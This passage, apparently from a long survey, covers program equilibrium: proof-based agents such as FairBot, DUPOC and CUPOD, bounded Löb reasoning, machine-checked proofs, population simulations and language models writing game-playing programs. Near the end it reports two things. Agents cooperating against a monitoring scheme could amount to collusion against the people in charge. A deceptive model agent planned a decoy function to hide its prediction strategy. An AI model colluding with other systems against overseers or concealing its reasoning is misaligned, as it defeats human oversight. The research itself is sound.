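The pattern in the table also explains why this procedure works on many other problems. Forum writers call the procedure modal UDT when they express it as a modal formula. Suppose the outcome depends only on the agent's action, and from some world on, each action always gives the same outcome. An agent whose proof system ignores the worlds before that point may start with a false statement, such as C→3. It acts on the statement at one world, and the result refutes it at every higher world. There are finitely many such false statements, so the agent eventually reaches a true statement about the best action and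 keeps acting on it. This is the idea behind the optimality result in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

Even on these problems, no single agent is best. For any agent of this kind, one can write a problem that calculates the agent's move and gives the top prize for any other move. That agent gets the second prize, while an agent with a stronger proof system can work out the first agent's move and take the top prize by making a different one.

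### Against FairBot

FairBot's move at a world depends on what the agent did at every lower world, so here the agent's early mistakes matter.

| World | First statement that passes | Agent | FairBot | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C→3 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | D→3 | D | C | 3 |
| 2 | D→3 | D | D | 1 |
| 3 | C→2 | C | D | 0 |
| 4 on | None | Default | D | 0 or 1 |

The first row is the same as before. At world 1 the agent defects, and FairBot, which has so far seen only cooperation, still cooperates. The agent earns the 3 it sought, so it defects again at world 2. FairBot defects there and at every later world because the agent defected at world 1. At world 3 the agent falls back on C→2, which was true at world 0, and earns nothing. By world 4, cooperating has earned both 2 and 0, and defecting has earned both 3 and 1. No statement that assigns a single payoff to a move fits these results,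 so the agent plays its default from then on.

If the default is D, both players get 1. If it is C, the agent gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. In the algorithm as Soares and Fallenstein wrote it, the default is C if C comes first on the list. CooperateBot, which doesn't reason, gets 2 against FairBot.

The failure can also be shown without worlds. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates. Suppose PA did prove this. It would then also prove "if the agent defects, it earns 3", because it would have refuted "the agent defects". The agent looks for that proof before it considers accepting 2, so it would find the proof and defect, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects.

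The agent first looks for a proof that it can exploit FairBot. The search fails, but PA can't prove that it does, because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. The best-to-worst search that protects the agent from misleading proofs about itself also prevents PA from proving that the agent will cooperate. Benson-Tilsen remarks that playing chicken forces the agent to be opaque, and an opaque agent can't get cooperation from an opponent that requires proof. PrudentBot runs the same test as FairBot, so both defect.

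Several obvious repairs don't work:

- **A stronger proof system for the agent.** The same sequence of moves starts at a higher world.
- **A stronger proof system for FairBot.** The agent goes on defecting for longer before FairBot responds, and the match ends the same way.
- **Nesov's rule.** An agent that plays chicken and then takes the move with the highest provable payoff makes exactly the moves in the table.
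- **Trying D before C.** The agent now defects at worlds 0 and 1 and cooperates from then on, while FairBot defects from world 1. The agent has a valid proof that cooperating earns 0 and no proof about defecting, so it cooperates. It earns 0 whatever its default.

A result from the previous section explains why rearranging the search can't help. Barasz and colleagues showed that an agent is still modal if its formula also mentions what PA proves about the agent's own moves. The proof-based agent is therefore a modal agent, and it has rank 0 because it considers only its own move and its opponent's. Any rank-0 agent that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof-based agent defects against CooperateBot, where its moves run C, D, D and so on, so it can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot.

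An agent could instead look for a proof of C→2 before it looks for a proof that it can earn 3. It would then cooperate with FairBot at every world, but it would also cooperate with CooperateBot.

In the earlier comparison, where each agent plays CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot once, PrudentBot earned 8 and FairBot earned 7. The proof-based agent earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 if its default is D, the same as DefectBot, and 4 if its default is C. It does better than DefectBot only when it meets agents like itself.

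### The same split in Newcomb's problem

The two tables also describe two versions of Newcomb's problem. Let C stand for taking one box and D for taking both. The payoffs of 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0 dollars correspond to 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the box when the program takes one box, the prediction always matches the choice, just as two copies' choices match. The agent takes one box and gets the million. Slepnev reports that his model does the same in Newcomb's problem and that the proof carries over to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

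If the predictor instead fills the box only when PA proves that the agent will take one box, she behaves like FairBot. The agent then makes its default move, and the box is empty. So the agent's success depends on how the predictor makes her prediction, even though both predictors fill the box only for agents that actually take one box.

### Updateless agents that differ slightly

FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems differ, as long as the systems share a core. Cooperation between proof-based updateless agents is much more fragile, for example when two otherwise identical agents differ in whether they consider C or D first.

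| World | C-first agent | D-first agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | 0, 3 |
| 1 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | D | C | 3, 0 |
| 3 | C | C | 2, 2 |
| 4 on | Default | Default | Depends on defaults |

By world 4, each agent has seen two different payoffs for each of its moves, so neither can prove anything useful. If each falls back on the first move on its own list, the agent that lists C first earns 0 and the one that lists D first earns 3. If both fall back on D, each earns 1. They both cooperate only if both default to C, and an agent that defaults to C earns 0 against FairBot.

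An agent can also do badly because its proof system differs from the other agent's. Suppose both agents consider C first and default to D, but one uses PA and the other uses PA+1. From world 4 on, the PA agent defects and earns 3, while the PA+1 agent cooperates and earns 0. PA+1 excludes world 0, where both cooperated, so the PA+1 agent can prove that cooperating earns 0 but can prove nothing about defecting. Demski complained about this sensitivity to proof systems, which is mild for FairBots but severe here.

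### What functional decision theory claims

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent also chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function. In their version of the twin game, each player gets a million dollars if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect. An agent following the theory cooperates, which agrees with the table for two copies. Schwarz takes their argument to assume that behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent.

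By that standard, the proof-based agent plays badly against FairBot. A defender of the theory could blame the proof search and reply that a functional decision theorist would cooperate. FairBot's move depends on the agent's function, so one might draw an arrow from the function to FairBot, as for a twin. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1. There is no arrow to CooperateBot, so the agent defects against it. PrudentBot makes the same moves in both matches, and many people would want the theory to recommend them.

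But the arrow misdescribes FairBot. FairBot responds to what PA can prove about the agent's function, which may differ from what the function outputs. With a default of C, the proof-based agent cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot still defects. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to address this difference because their worked examples specify the dependence in advance. To get the recommended result against FairBot, an agent's cooperation must be provable in PA, and the reasoning that leads the agent to cooperate must not make that cooperation unprovable.

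## Agents with limited proof searches

FairBot, PrudentBot and the proof-based updateless agent all act on whether a proof exists, however long it might be. A program that has to finish needs a limit on its proof search. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) defines a version of FairBot that looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The notation □_kX means that X has a proof of at most k characters.

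### What the limit breaks

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on Löb's theorem: if PA proves □X→X, then PA proves X. The theorem fails for a fixed k if □ is replaced by □_k, which means "provable in at most k characters". For example, let X be "0 = 1". Only finitely many texts have k characters or fewer, so PA can prove case by case that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. PA therefore proves □_k(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because it proves that □_k(0 = 1) is false, but it doesn't prove 0 = 1 if it is consistent.

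Each step of the argument also adds length. If X→Y has a proof of length a, and X has one of length b, then joining them gives a proof of Y slightly longer than a + b. If X has a proof of length k, PA can prove that it has one, but this second proof may be longer than the first. Critch writes E(k) for the greatest length it can need. These increases don't matter when searches are unlimited, but a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters defects if the shortest proof it needs has k + 1.

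Raising the limit k doesn't obviously help, because k is part of FairBot's text. Changing it changes both the program and the statement to be proved about it. Even naming the program can exceed the limit. Standard PA represents five as five successor symbols and a 0, so writing k takes more than k characters. Critch therefore uses a proof system S that extends PA and represents numbers in binary, where k takes about log₂ k digits, or 20 for a million.

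### The bounded theorem

Critch's solution is to prove something about every k at once. Let p(k) be a statement with the number k left open, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be the length of proof that the search allows. His parametric bounded Löb's theorem is:

**Suppose S proves, in a single proof covering every k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Suppose also that f(k) grows faster than E(c × lg k) for every constant c. Then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.**

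Requiring a single proof for all limits rules out the counterexample above. PA can check any one limit, but a single proof that no limit ever yields a proof of 0 = 1 would prove PA's own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. The growth condition rules out budgets that stop growing at some fixed number, since PA could then verify the premise for a false statement with a finite check. Critch expects that in a realistic proof system, checking a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length. f(k) then only needs to grow faster than lg k, and FairBot's budget of k grows much faster than that.

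The proof uses a smaller budget, g(k), which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If f(k) is k and checking takes a fixed multiple, g(k) = √k works. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a helper sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k), then p(k)". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k).
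2. By checking that proof, S gets a second proof, of length at most E(g(k)), that the first one exists.
3. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k), by the definition of ψ(k). Its length is g(k) + E(g(k)) plus some multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
4. The theorem's premise then gives p(k).
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), then p(k) holds. This is ψ(k) itself, so S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of some fixed length N.
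6. Putting a particular number in place of k gives a proof of ψ(k) for that number. Its length is at most 2N + lg k plus a constant, which fits within g(k) once k is large.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give p(k).

Line 6 indicates roughly how large k must be. If g(k) is √k, then k must exceed roughly 4N², so an illustrative N of 10,000 characters would require a k of about 400 million. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for their proof system but don't calculate it. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

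### DUPOC and CUPOD

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the limited FairBot DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection".

| | Searches, up to length k, for a proof that | If it finds one | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k)** | its opponent cooperates with it | C | D |
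| **CUPOD(k)** | its opponent defects against it | D | C |

If S is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, and CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. CUPOD's behavior depends heavily on its proof-length limit. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and earns 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds a proof that DefectBot defects and defects too.

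When DUPOC(k) plays its own copy, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of length at most k, the program finds it and cooperates. S can prove this for every k at once, so the bounded theorem applies, and two DUPOCs cooperate once k is large enough. The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CUPODs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, in several audiences, what two DUPOCs would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

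Two CUPODs defect against each other when their search limits are large enough, even though CUPOD looks nicer than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. As with unlimited searches, the self-fulfilling proof leads both programs to the move they make on finding a proof, which for CUPOD is defection. At very small limits, where neither program can prove anything, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect.

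Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and that becoming more transparent could then end their cooperation. They advise an institution that is about to reveal its inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. This advice assumes that an institution's rules determine its conduct roughly as code determines a program's behaviour, which is often doubtful.

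The result extends to agents that cooperate probabilistically. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

Trying every text in turn would still take far too long, but the theorem holds whatever order the agents try them in. If two DUPOCs both start with the text that proves they cooperate, they finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a home computer could run such a match by trying promising proofs first.

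### Which opponents DUPOC can cooperate with

Critch's 2016 paper extends the result to programs that are not copies of each other. A proof about a program has to refer to that program, so longer code generally needs longer proofs. He therefore adds an allowance, G, to the length limit, and G grows with the length of the opponent's code. An agent with limit k is G-fair if S proves that the agent cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof, of length at most k + G(length of the opponent's code), that the opponent cooperates with the agent.

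Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other once both limits are high enough, provided G grows fast enough. If checking a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length, an allowance of a little over 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters, or about 6 million for a program of 1,000 characters. The agents can have different limits and use different programming languages, but both must search for proofs in S.

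The definition requires an agent to cooperate when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but also allows it to cooperate without one. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair, so G-fair agents can be exploitable. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove.

CUPOD also fails to be G-fair. S is sound, so if it proves that an opponent cooperates, it doesn't also prove that the opponent defects, and CUPOD cooperates. But G-fairness requires S itself to prove, for every limit, that CUPOD cooperates with such opponents. The argument above relies on S being consistent, which S can't prove.

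Levine refers to a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument without explaining the repair, which suggests that the original had a gap. Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked the case of two identical DUPOCs, so at least that result doesn't depend on the repair.

### The match between DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k) with a large k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They listed this as the third of ten open problems.

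With unlimited searches, the chain of worlds determines the outcome of the match. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. At every later world, DUPOC defects because CUPOD defects at world 0, and CUPOD cooperates because DUPOC cooperates at world 0. But this method ignores the lengths of proofs.

When proof searches are limited, soundness rules out only the case where DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. For both to cooperate, DUPOC would have to prove that CUPOD cooperates, which means proving that CUPOD's search fails. For both to defect, CUPOD would have to prove that DUPOC's search fails. Löb's theorem requires that a proof of an outcome would bring that outcome about, and that isn't true of either outcome here.

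Symmetry doesn't settle how DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other. Exchanging C and D throughout DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, which suggests that they would make opposite moves and, since DUPOC is unexploitable, that DUPOC would be the one to defect. But Critch and colleagues point out that the exchange doesn't change the proof checker. If the checker's language codes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a statement about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the matching statement about defection. One search could then succeed at a limit where the other fails.

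### Exchanging C and D inside the proofs

Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA with two new symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts the same. Their proof then goes as follows:

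1. Take any proof in the system and exchange the two action symbols throughout. Each logical step remains valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears. The axioms of PA don't mention the actions, and the system includes the new axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length.
2. So a statement has a proof of length at most k if and only if the exchanged statement does.
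3. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). Exchanging C and D turns this into the statement that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k), which is what CUPOD(k) tries to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable.
5. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects and earns 3, and CUPOD cooperates and earns 0.

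Step 3 needs some care because arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, which contains no C or D to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues give a program and its mirror image the same number, then attach the symbols C and D in an order that shows which program is meant. Exchanging the symbols then turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

The result holds for every k, including small ones, but both programs must have the same limit. It has been shown only for this proof system. Critch and colleagues had asked about any system that meets a few general conditions on efficiency, and a system that encodes the two actions unevenly could behave differently. The paper is a 2026 preprint.

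### The machine-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation in Lean 4 covers these limited searches. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. A sceptical reader therefore has to examine ten definitions and trust an existing library of formal logic.

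About 96,000 of the lines deal with the work needed to check a proof from inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is at most a fixed multiple of the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This is enough because the bounded theorem applies the bound only to proofs whose length is a power of lg k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k when k is large.

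The same work refutes one of Critch and colleagues' examples. DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against every program once k is large. Critch and colleagues had set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Suppose S can prove in a little under k symbols that DIMCID defects. Then S can also prove the implication within k symbols, because the implication is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So a short enough proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and the bounded theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. This also solves another of the ten problems by showing that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other.

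### Proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues analyze the matches among twelve programs, 78 in all counting each program's match against itself. They settle 69 of them. In each of the nine still open, one program's move depends on whether it can prove, within its own limit, that another program's proof search fails.

One of the nine pits DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot(k). CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC also cooperates if there is a proof, at most k symbols long, that this search of length k fails. Otherwise it defects and earns 3.

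Such a proof must sometimes be longer than the search limit. Consider a program that searches up to length k for a proof that it defects against its own copy, and cooperates if it finds one. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of this has length k or less. Similarly, when DUPOC plays CUPOD, CUPOD cooperates because its search fails, but DUPOC finds no proof of this within the same limit.

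In the nine open cases, the proof length needed depends on how briefly S can prove part of its own consistency. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that DefectBot cooperates. S easily proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would give a contradiction in S at most slightly longer than k symbols. Proving that S has no contradiction of about that length is therefore enough to show that the search fails.

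For any particular length n, S can prove that it has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. One way is to check every possible text up to that length, but that proof would be enormous. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0, which doesn't rule out a proof much shorter than n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether about n symbols are enough the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know it is open. They prove that if the missing proof in any of the nine matches fit within the limit, the answer would be yes.

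The unlimited PrudentBot avoided the same obstacle by running its second test in PA+1. A limited PrudentBot cannot avoid it this way if all its searches share one limit. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a limited version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one, but its behaviour depends on the open question of whether proofs of failure fit within the limit. If they do, it cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy; otherwise it ends in mutual defection with both. The twelve-program calculations assume that the proofs don't fit, and Duclaux and colleagues repeat their main analysis on the opposite assumption.

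## Experiments with program libraries and language models

How well a program does depends on which other programs it meets, so several researchers have matched many programs against each other to see which do well. LessWrong users held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2013 in which each program could read its opponent's source code, and Alex Mennen published the results that year. Duclaux and colleagues later studied some of the entries alongside proof-searching agents, which were too slow for the tournament. The researchers prove how each match would end instead of playing it.

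### Eight programs

Their main library contains DUPOC and CUPOD, which have the same large limit on proof length, and six simpler programs. A program still earns 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting alone, but it earns 0 instead of 1 for mutual defection and −1 instead of 0 for cooperating alone. The last three columns of the table show what each program earns against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC.

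| Program | Cooperates if | CooperateBot | TitForTatBot | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | Opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DUPOC | It finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | It finds no proof that the opponent defects against it | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | Never | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OBot | Opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
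| DBot | Opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| EBot | Opponent defects against DefectBot but cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent | 3 | −1 | −1 |

DUPOC's matches against DBot and EBot depend on the open question of whether a failed proof search has a short proof of its failure. The table assumes that it doesn't. If it does, both matches end in mutual cooperation.

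A player may also choose a program at random, so an equilibrium can be a pair of mixtures. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation (16).** Both players use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, and each earns 2.
- **Partial cooperation (1).** Each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11 matches out of 18, and each earns 1.5 on average.
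- **Full defection (4).** Each player uses DefectBot, sometimes mixed with OBot, and earns 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC at least 1/9 of the time. This follows from the table, because no other program can earn more than 2 against the mixture. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so CooperateBot's share can be at most 2/3. At that share, matches with CooperateBot add 4/3 to OBot's expected payoff. OBot earns 3 against TitForTatBot, so TitForTatBot's share can be at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC. If CooperateBot's share is smaller, DUPOC's minimum share is larger.

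This result depends on OBot being in the library. Without OBot, everyone could use TitForTatBot, since none of the remaining programs earns more than 2 against it. DUPOC would then be unnecessary, although it would still be the safer choice if someone later wrote OBot.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Finding the equilibria doesn't settle which of them players would end up in. Duclaux and colleagues study this with replicator dynamics, which treats the programs as a large population matched at random. Each program's share changes at the rate

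share × (the program's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

No program reasons about the population, and every change in the shares changes what each program earns.

All 1,000 starting populations reached full cooperation. They were drawn at random, with every possible mixture of the eight programs equally likely. DUPOC survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it. These three programs cooperate with one another, so once the others have died out, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing.

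A random mixture usually contains a fair number of DUPOCs, which makes cooperation easier to reach. If nearly every other agent is DefectBot or OBot, DUPOC does better than its rivals only when it meets another DUPOC, so it spreads very slowly when it is rare.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the study with other libraries. The ten-program library adds two "troll" programs: one cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, and the other cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The twelve-program library also adds the proof-based program CIMCIC and its mirror image.

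| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD) | 100% |
| Eight programs | 100% |
| Eight programs, if failed searches have short proofs | 95.9% |
| Ten programs | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs | 100% |

DefectBot scores 3 against the troll aimed at DUPOC, while DUPOC scores 0, which gives DefectBot an early advantage. In the ten-program library, 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Neither troll appears in any fully cooperative equilibrium, so a program can affect where a population ends up even if it doesn't survive. With CIMCIC added, every population cooperated again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in all of them.

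All these libraries come from one group of researchers, and each program exists in only one version. Replicator dynamics can't produce new programs, whereas a person entering a contest could write one. The results therefore support only the claim that, in populations like these, cooperation based on proofs can spread without anyone planning it.

### Programs that know only part of the truth

Agents rarely have each other's exact code. They may be able to question another AI system but not see its internal workings, or they may know only that it comes from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that receive a belief about their opponent in place of its code. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program in the library, and it depends on the program the opponent submitted.

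Each program applies its usual rule to every candidate on the list. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose DUPOC assigns 85% probability to its opponent being another DUPOC and 15% to its being DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if it is 0.9. DUPOC can now be exploited, because its proofs are about the candidates, and the real opponent may be DefectBot.

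The researchers generate beliefs about the opponent in two ways, both of which give more probability to programs that resemble the real one. The behavioural method counts how many opponents in the library a candidate program and the real one treat differently. The syntactic method counts how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. To compare the methods, the researchers define transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. At 0 a program learns nothing about its opponent, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces.

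For each level of caution, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remains one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural | Transparency needed, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. No population below them did, and most ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges with the behavioural method, populations instead cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated in only about a fifth of matches.

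With a caution of 1, programs need full transparency because any belief short of certainty gives DefectBot some probability. DUPOC would never cooperate with DefectBot, so its total stays below 1 under any such belief.

The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that failed searches have no short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, full cooperation is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency. Increasing transparency can then remove a cooperative equilibrium before a further increase restores it.

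Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a possible danger. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to challenge or report another. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both do better when neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means collusion against the people in charge. The researchers also point to the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where some agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others. They find this puzzling, but their experiment doesn't explain it, since it involves only short programs written for one game.

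### When transparency makes no difference

Information about an opponent helps only if it reveals what the opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues express this as a theorem about undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief it receives, it can switch to another program that takes any action it likes and leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. If both players have them, the equilibria in which each player submits a single program lead to the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria in which each player picks a single action.

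The proof is short:

1. Take any such equilibrium of the program game, and suppose that one player's action isn't its best reply to the other's action.
2. That player can switch to a program that takes the best reply and that the opponent can't tell apart from the original.
3. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action.
4. The player who switched now earns more, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.

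Each player's action must therefore already be a best reply to the other's, so the actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, two programs that always play a base-game equilibrium are themselves in equilibrium, however much information they have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

If an opponent observes only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's author can make it defect on every other input. Testing deters this only if the program can't tell a real match from a test, as when the ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent.

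### Language models as players

Large language models can read and write code, so researchers can ask them to play program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether the models understand programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

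OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code. It still got 84.2% right after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "Tit for Tat". Strategies that involve chance were harder to classify. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

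Each run had ten stages. At each stage, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program that could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and allowed others to deceive.

All three kinds of agent did best when paired with a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the programs by strategy. In its classification, the deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, while the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences.

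One deceptive agent playing the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always moved predictably. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and to leave any mention of looking ahead out of the code. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but had no decoy.

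In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage. They read their opponent's code most in the first stage, then came to rely on the opponent's past moves, and many ended up close to tit for tat. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium in a single round, because repeated play can sustain cooperation even when programs can't read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

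The researchers also used replicator dynamics to compare the three instructions. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. They describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the method compares only the average scores of three instructions, not all the programs a player could submit.

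A separate experiment comes closer to CliqueBot's problem of recognising a program with different text. The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two program writers coordinate. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating first and playing tit for tat when the code was hard to judge. Two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round, so the high rate doesn't show that the programs recognised each other.

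### Writing a best reply to the opponent's code

In the experiments described above, the submitted program reads the opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model, o4-mini, reads it instead and writes a program that should do well against it. The researchers run the program and return any errors and scores to the model, which revises it. The two players take turns, and the procedure keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined score. The finished programs don't read each other, so they depend on each other only because the model read one while writing the other.

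Lin and colleagues tested this on games in which the players' interests coincide. In the Climbing Game, both players receive the payoff in the chosen cell:

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Action 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The players reached 11 each almost at once, and they also found the best outcome in two similar games. Reading the opponent's code can't fully explain this. If both players start with action 1, neither has a reason to switch while the other stays put, though both could earn 11. The model probably recognised the best outcome from the description of the game. In a harder task, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, the results were unstable and got worse towards the end.

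None of these games tempts a player to defect, so the experiments don't test whether having a language model read code could sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lin and colleagues propose this as a practical substitute for proof, since no general method can determine what every possible program will do. But it would give up the guarantee that protects FairBot and DUPOC from defectors. Even the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test misjudged about one strategy in eight, and none of the strategies was written to fool it.

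## Bargaining: when there are many ways to cooperate

Two programs that want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma have an obvious outcome to aim for. Many other games have several outcomes that leave everyone better off than if they fail to agree, and the players rank these outcomes differently. Each player may then know exactly what the other will do and still not know how they should divide the gain.

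### The better predictor loses

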